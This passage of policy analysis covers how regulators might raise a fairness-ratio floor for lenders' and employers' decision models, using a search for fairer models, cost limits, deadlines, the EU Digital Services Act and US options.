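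The bank would then have to decide how far to raise the floor. If it set the new minimum at candidate 1's ratio of 0.86, the bank could breach it in an unlucky year, and would have a reason to avoid large improvements in future. Setting the floor at 0.80 would protect most of the gain and allow for chance variation from year to year.

If the search finds nothing, the bank stays at 0.67, so the combined rule guarantees no more than the floor does. A regulator could add a fixed deadline once enough lenders with similar applicants had shown that a higher ratio was achievable, as Japan does with refrigerators. Banks might meet an earlier deadline just by refusing more people from group A.

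Somebody also has to choose the 1% and the 5%, since no statistical method can determine them. A lender with thin profits might reasonably ask for a lower limit. But it would have to state the limit before seeing the candidate models, which makes it harder to call every fairer model too expensive.

The review should cover people as well as software, so an employer that kept its recruiters would face the same review as one that replaced them with a tool.

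The Digital Services Act requires the yearly assessment and the outside audit, but it sets no minimum standard with a deadline. In the United States, a state could try the whole design under its own law. A federal agency that required it for errors involving race would contradict the Justice Department's current view, but the agency could apply the same schedule to other errors, such as missed diagnoses or wrongful refusals across all applicants.
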